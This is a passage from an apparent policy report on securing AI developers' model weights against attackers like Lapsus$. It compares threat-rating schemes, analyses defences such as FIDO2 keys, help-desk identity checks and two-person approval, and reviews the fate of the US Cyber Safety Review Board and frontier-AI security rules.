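Planners can rate an attacker's skill, money, aims and choice of targets separately, so that a weakness in one does not hide a strength in another. Security teams already use such schemes, which describe Lapsus$ better than a single rank does. But they are harder to turn into a public promise, so any change to RAND's scale should keep most of its simplicity.

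### Lapsus$ on separate scales

The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a general handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has assessors rate an adversary's capability, intent and targeting, each on five levels from very low to very high. Capability combines expertise, resources and opportunities. It is low if these are limited and support one successful attack, and moderate if they support several. Lapsus$ succeeded repeatedly, which suggests a moderate capability rating even if its budget was low.

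The intent rating is low for an adversary who seeks sensitive information without caring about detection. This fits Lapsus$ well, but "low" could mislead anyone who takes it to mean that the attacker wants little. Adversaries rate higher if they try to stay hidden or to cripple an organisation's main work, so an assessor might rate Lapsus$ higher for attacks in which it deleted a victim's systems.

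An adversary has low targeting if it looks for opportunities among a class of valuable organisations, and very high targeting if it persistently pursues a single organisation through its employees, suppliers and partners. Lapsus$ fits parts of both descriptions, because it moved on quickly but studied employees and attacked through suppliers.

STIX, a standard format in which security teams exchange information about attackers, rates skill separately from resources, because a very skilled attacker may have few resources and an unskilled one may have those of a crime ring. Its section *6.11 Threat Actor Sophistication* lists seven levels of skill, from "none" to "strategic", the level of an attacker who can plant weaknesses in supply chains. *6.2 Attack Resource Level* lists six levels of resources, from an individual to a government, and draws on a library of attacker types that Intel published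 in 2007.

| Factor | Closest rating for Lapsus$ | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NIST capability | Moderate | Several successful attacks, with an unknown budget |
| NIST intent | Low, or higher where it destroyed systems | Stole sensitive information with little concern about detection |
| NIST targeting | Between low and very high | Little persistence, but close study of employees and suppliers |
| STIX sophistication | Around "intermediate" | Competent use of other people's tools and no known zero-day |
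| STIX resources | "Club" or "team" | More than an individual, less than an organisation |

These ratings are judgements, but they give a defender information that a rank between OC2 and OC3 does not. An attacker with low intent in NIST's sense does little to hide, so fast detection should work well. An attacker rated highly for attacking through suppliers may never need to approach the developer's own staff.

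Neither scheme has a separate rating for skill at deceiving and recruiting people, which is what Lapsus$ did best, so a planner would have to add that rating. NIST's scheme also combines expertise with resources, which STIX separates.

### Why one scale is easier to promise

NIST's scheme rates attackers on three factors with five levels each, which allows 125 combinations. A developer can announce that it has reached SL3, and an auditor can look for the controls that SL3 requires. It is much harder to say what the public should expect from a company that rates its likely attackers moderate on one factor, low on another and very high on the third.

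Before NIST's guide, Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, had used nearly the same three factors to choose one of five levels of preparedness. Their paper, *How Do You Assess Your Organization’s Cyber Threat Level?*, gives the example of an extremist group with a capability of 3, an intent of 5 and a targeting level of 4. One organisation could prepare for the highest of these numbers and another for the lowest. Bodeau and colleagues let each organisation choose its method, but expect it to use that method for all its adversaries.

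The choice could put Lapsus$ anywhere from level 2 to level 5, because the group has a capability of 3, an intent of 2 and a targeting level between 2 and 5. Two developers could then agree on every fact about the group and still promise very different protection, which RAND built its scale to avoid.

Private additions to a shared scheme cause a similar problem. OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2021), the current version of the standard, lets a program that receives a custom field it doesn't understand either ignore the field or refuse the data. If each AI developer invented its own factors, outsiders would have just as much trouble comparing them.

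A reasonable compromise is to use separate ratings for analysis and a single level for the promise, and to publish one rule that connects them. Every developer would have to use the same rule.

### Four possible changes

The Lapsus$ attacks suggest four changes to RAND's scheme. Only the extension to contractors has been directly advocated in published work. The other three build on existing guidance but are inferences from the record.

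| Change | Published support | What an auditor could check | Effect on simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate insider access separately | NIST lists insiders as separate types of threat; applying this to RAND's scale is an inference | What one employee's or contractor's account can reach | One extra label |
| Count expected attempts | RAND warns about repeated attempts; building them into the levels is an inference | Whether the company used the agreed number | Large, unless one body sets the number |
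| Extend levels to contractors and suppliers | The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends similar standards for them | Contracts, devices and accounts | None for the scale, but a wider audit |
| Revise ranks as AI tools spread | NIST recommends updating assessments as capabilities change; a schedule tied to AI is an inference | Which dated edition the company used | Small, if every promise names its edition |

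Tier models could add a separate label for insider access with three values: none, an ordinary account, and an account with access to sensitive systems. A small crew that bribes a support contractor would then be rated "OC2 with an ordinary account" and would not move up to OC3 once the contractor takes the bribe. With such a label, Anthropic would also have had to say whether its promise to stop criminals covers those who bribe an engineer.

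Earlier scales suggest that insiders have no natural place in a single ranking. The MITRE researchers put domestic insiders at level 2 of 5, with small, loosely affiliated groups and below professional organised crime, while RAND put insiders level with crime syndicates. Both choices are defensible, because an insider has little money but a lot of access. Adding a label for access makes a security promise slightly longer, but an auditor can test it by checking what a given account can open.

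**Expected attempts.** RAND could apply its threshold of about 20 per cent to a whole year of operations instead of to each operation. If a company expects 30 independent attempts in a year, each must have less than a 0.7 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.8^(1/30)) to keep the yearly risk below 20 per cent. The experts would then have to estimate small chances of success more precisely than RAND's lowest band allows.

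The objection about auditing applies most strongly to this change. Without a reliable count of attempts, a developer that wanted to look safe could assume a low number. An outside body could prevent this by setting one number for all developers of a similar size. That number would still be a guess, partly because attackers change their methods in response to defences, which NIST calls threat shifting. Until better data exist, developers could publish the number they assume and keep the levels as they are.

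**Contractors and suppliers.** The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that companies write security requirements into contracts and hold outsourcing contractors to standards similar to their own. RAND's SL2 already includes reviews of vendors' security. A stronger version would require anyone whose account can reach the developer's systems to meet the developer's own security level for that access. The scale would not change, so its promise would stay just as simple.

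Small suppliers may not be able to afford this. A developer can help by supplying the computers and security keys itself, much as Okta decided to manage every outside device with access to its support tools. Contracts help less with free software such as Trivy, whose makers may owe their users nothing. There, a developer has to rely on its own measures, such as pinning the version it uses and keeping few credentials in its build systems.

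RAND could keep its tier definitions and rescore the attack vectors at fixed intervals, or after a test shows a large jump in what AI agents can do. NIST's guide advises organisations to monitor adversaries' capabilities and update their assessments, but lets them decide how often. The MITRE researchers noted that some organisations assume an adversary's capability will eventually catch up with its ambitions, which is reasonable for a group that can rent an AI agent.

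Frequent revision could make a developer's promise to meet "SL3" hard to enforce, because the level might require more next year than it does today. Dated editions would solve most of this, as long as each developer said which edition it had met and how soon it would move to the next. The scoring method changed between 2024 and 2026, and it would also have to stay the same so that planners can compare scores from different years.

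### How a security key defeats a fake login page

An attacker who collects a login code on a fake page can pass it to the real site within seconds. A FIDO2 key prevents this because its answer is valid for only one site:

1. When the employee registers the key, it creates a pair of linked secrets for the site's web address. The site stores the public half, and the private half stays on the key.
2. At each login, the site sends a random number called a challenge.
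3. The browser passes the challenge to the key together with the address of the page that is actually open.
4. The employee touches the key, which signs the challenge and the address with the private half.
5. The site uses the public half to check the signature, and rejects it if the address or the challenge is wrong.

If an employee tries to log in on a fake page, the browser gives the key the fake address. The key holds no secret for that address, so the login fails even if the employee doesn't notice anything wrong. The key also defeats SIM swaps, since no code goes to a phone. It defeats repeated approval requests too, since the employee has to touch the key at the computer where the login takes place.

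The evidence that security keys protect accounts is unusually good. A 2019 study by Google and university researchers found that text-message codes blocked 76 per cent of targeted attacks on accounts, phone prompts blocked 90 per cent, and security keys blocked all of them. The study covered Google accounts, so it doesn't show how well keys work at a company whose help desk would give an attacker a replacement key.

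In the summer of 2022, criminals sent employees of Twilio and Cloudflare text messages with links to fake login pages. Researchers linked the criminals to the 0ktapus group, which the Board also studied. At Twilio, the attackers got in and reached customers' data. Three Cloudflare employees also typed in their passwords, but Cloudflare required security keys and the attackers could not log in. A comparison of two companies proves little by itself, but the attack on Cloudflare failed at login, the step that a security key protects.

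Security keys cost roughly $25 to $60 each. Giving two $50 keys to each of 3,000 employees and contractors would cost a developer $300,000, or about 0.4 per cent of the reported cost of training GPT-4. The Board found that workflow and usability are the main obstacles. Staff lose keys, some older systems don't support them, and companies often keep text-message codes as a backup. An attacker can choose the backup, so a company gets the full benefit only after it removes the weaker methods.

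### Identity checks at the help desk

An employee who has lost a key needs a way to get a new one, and the help desk has to decide whether the caller is that employee. Each common check has a known weakness:

| Check | How it works | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal questions | The caller gives a staff number or an old address | Research, or data from an earlier breach |
| Callback | The help desk rings the number on file | SIM swap, or an earlier call to change the number |
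| Manager's approval | A manager confirms the request | A hijacked chat account, or a hurried manager |
| Video call with identity document | Staff compare the face, the document and the company's records | A forged document or AI-generated video; poor records at an outsourced desk |
| Visit in person | The employee shows identification at an office | A bribed or careless member of staff; impractical for many remote workers |

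Combining identity checks helps only if one stolen item doesn't defeat them all. A callback and a text-message code both depend on the phone number, so a single SIM swap defeats both. One theft is less likely to defeat both a video call and confirmation from a manager whom the help desk rings on a known number. A company can also delay the reset by a few hours and notify the real employee through every other channel, which gives them time to object.

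Help desk staff have reasons to skip these steps, since employers often judge them by how quickly they solve problems. In a July 2025 lawsuit, the consumer goods company Clorox alleged that staff at its contractor Cognizant had reset passwords and MFA for a caller in 2023 without checking who he was. Clorox put the damage at about $380 million, which gives some evidence of what a failed check might cost, but Cognizant disputed responsibility and the facts are not settled.

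Proper checks are much less burdensome. If a company handles 20 resets a day and adds a ten-minute video call to each, the extra work takes a little over three hours a day. The bigger problem may be an engineer getting locked out during an emergency. A company can prepare for that by issuing spare keys in advance, which also reduces the number of resets.

### Why a second approval limits a bribe

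If two people must approve a sensitive action, bribing one employee is no longer enough. If each engineer with access to the weights has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance per year of accepting a bribe, requiring two accomplices instead of one cuts the yearly risk from about 5 to 0.1 per cent with 50 engineers, and from about 39 to 9 per cent with 500. A company therefore gains most if it also gives few people access.

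These invented figures assume that the second person reads each request before approving it. If colleagues approve half of all requests without reading them, one bribed engineer succeeds half the time, and the risk with 50 engineers falls only from about 5 to about 2.5 per cent. The engineers' choices may not be independent either, because someone who has taken a bribe can recruit a friend. The control works best when the system assigns the second person at random and shows them exactly what the requester wants to do.

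Approval also slows work, so it suits rare actions such as copying weights or raising an egress limit. It would be a poor way to protect ordinary source code, which programmers read all day.

### Which intrusions these defences would have interrupted

The public record allows a fairly confident answer only for Okta, because the entry routes at Nvidia and Microsoft remain unknown.

| Defence | Board's advice | RAND's levels | Nvidia | Microsoft | Okta |
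|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO2 keys | Recommended | SL2 | Unknown | Yes, if the attackers passed on or intercepted a code; no, if they took an open session or paid an insider | Perhaps at Sitel's own login, but not on a computer already logged in to Okta |
| Strict help-desk checks | In line with its call for better authentication | Needed to keep SL2's security keys effective | Unknown | Only if a reset gave access to the account | No sign that a reset gave access |
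| Two-person approval | Not among its key recommendations | In line with SL3's controls on insiders | Might have protected the signing certificates | Little effect on reading code | Could have blocked password resets, but not the viewing of customer data |
| Equal standards for contractors | Recommended | Partly covered by SL2's vendor reviews | Unknown | No known contractor | Probably, if the rules had covered remote-control software and prompt reporting |

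Security keys alone would probably not have stopped the Okta intrusion. Okta also needed control over the contractor's devices. An SL2 developer that reviewed vendors only by questionnaire could have missed the same weakness.

Nvidia's best-documented loss was of code-signing keys, which a different measure would have protected. Since June 2023, industry rules have required companies to keep the secret keys of publicly trusted code-signing certificates in hardware that resists copying. An intruder inside the network may still be able to misuse such a key, but can't easily steal it.

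The Board also found that effective companies ran their emergency response over separate channels that the attackers could not monitor. This would have kept Lapsus$ off its victims' crisis calls, though not out of any of the three companies.

### What became of the Board

The Board called for a national roadmap towards logins without passwords, stricter identity checks before phone companies move a customer's number, and programmes to steer young people away from cybercrime. It also urged US regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, to act against SIM swaps. The Board had no power to enforce its advice, and there is no public count of how many companies followed it.

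The Federal Communications Commission adopted rules in November 2023 that require secure identity checks before such a move, but it later postponed the compliance date. It had proposed similar rules in 2021, so the Board deserves only part of the credit.

In its report on Lapsus$, the Board also asked Congress to establish it in law and give it a limited power to demand evidence. Congress did not do so before the administration changed. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the Board's members, as SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reports. In its memo, the department ended the memberships of several advisory committees, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources".

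In a letter published in May, senators urged the department to re-establish the Board (Senator Warner's office, 2025). The department's deputy secretary had said that the Board would return "at the right time", according to SC Media. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) still described it that September as being at a fork in the road.

Lawmakers proposed replacements in 2026. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Ed Markey that would also let a federal board investigate oversight failures at companies such as OpenAI. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported another proposal on 18 November. A board that investigates only AI-driven attacks might not cover a crew that phoned an AI developer's help desk. Either board would also examine failures mainly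 after they happened.

### Does anyone test AI developers against such attacks?

No US federal rule appears to require such a test. The White House order of June 2026 concerns what models can do and gives the government no role in checking how well developers guard them. According to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), agencies will measure models' cyber abilities and invite developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing of models.

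California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft by people inside or outside the company. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories to naming the attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. Both make a developer's promises easier to examine, but neither sets a standard that a help desk must meet.

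Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, drew on seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to outline four options for AI:

| Option | Main way of checking | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | Inspections and independent government penetration tests | High | High |
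| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Outside audits and regular vulnerability scans | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Outside audits and regular vulnerability scans | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No required check | Low | Low |

The ratings are Mitch and colleagues' judgements, not measurements. The choice of check is especially important for attacks like those of Lapsus$, because a vulnerability scan looks for flaws in software and won't reveal that a support contractor gives new login credentials to anyone with a convincing story. In a penetration test, hired attackers try to break in, and they can phone the help desk if the rules allow it. Only the first option requires such tests, though the fourth could give developers voluntary access to the government's testers.

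Even a direct test needs many attempts to support a strong claim. If testers make 30 independent calls to a help desk and every one fails, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. It would take about 300 failed calls, with no successes, to show that the rate is below 1 per cent. A developer could make that many calls, but testing whether its staff would accept a bribe is much harder, because a realistic offer could damage trust and tempt people who would never otherwise have faced the choice.
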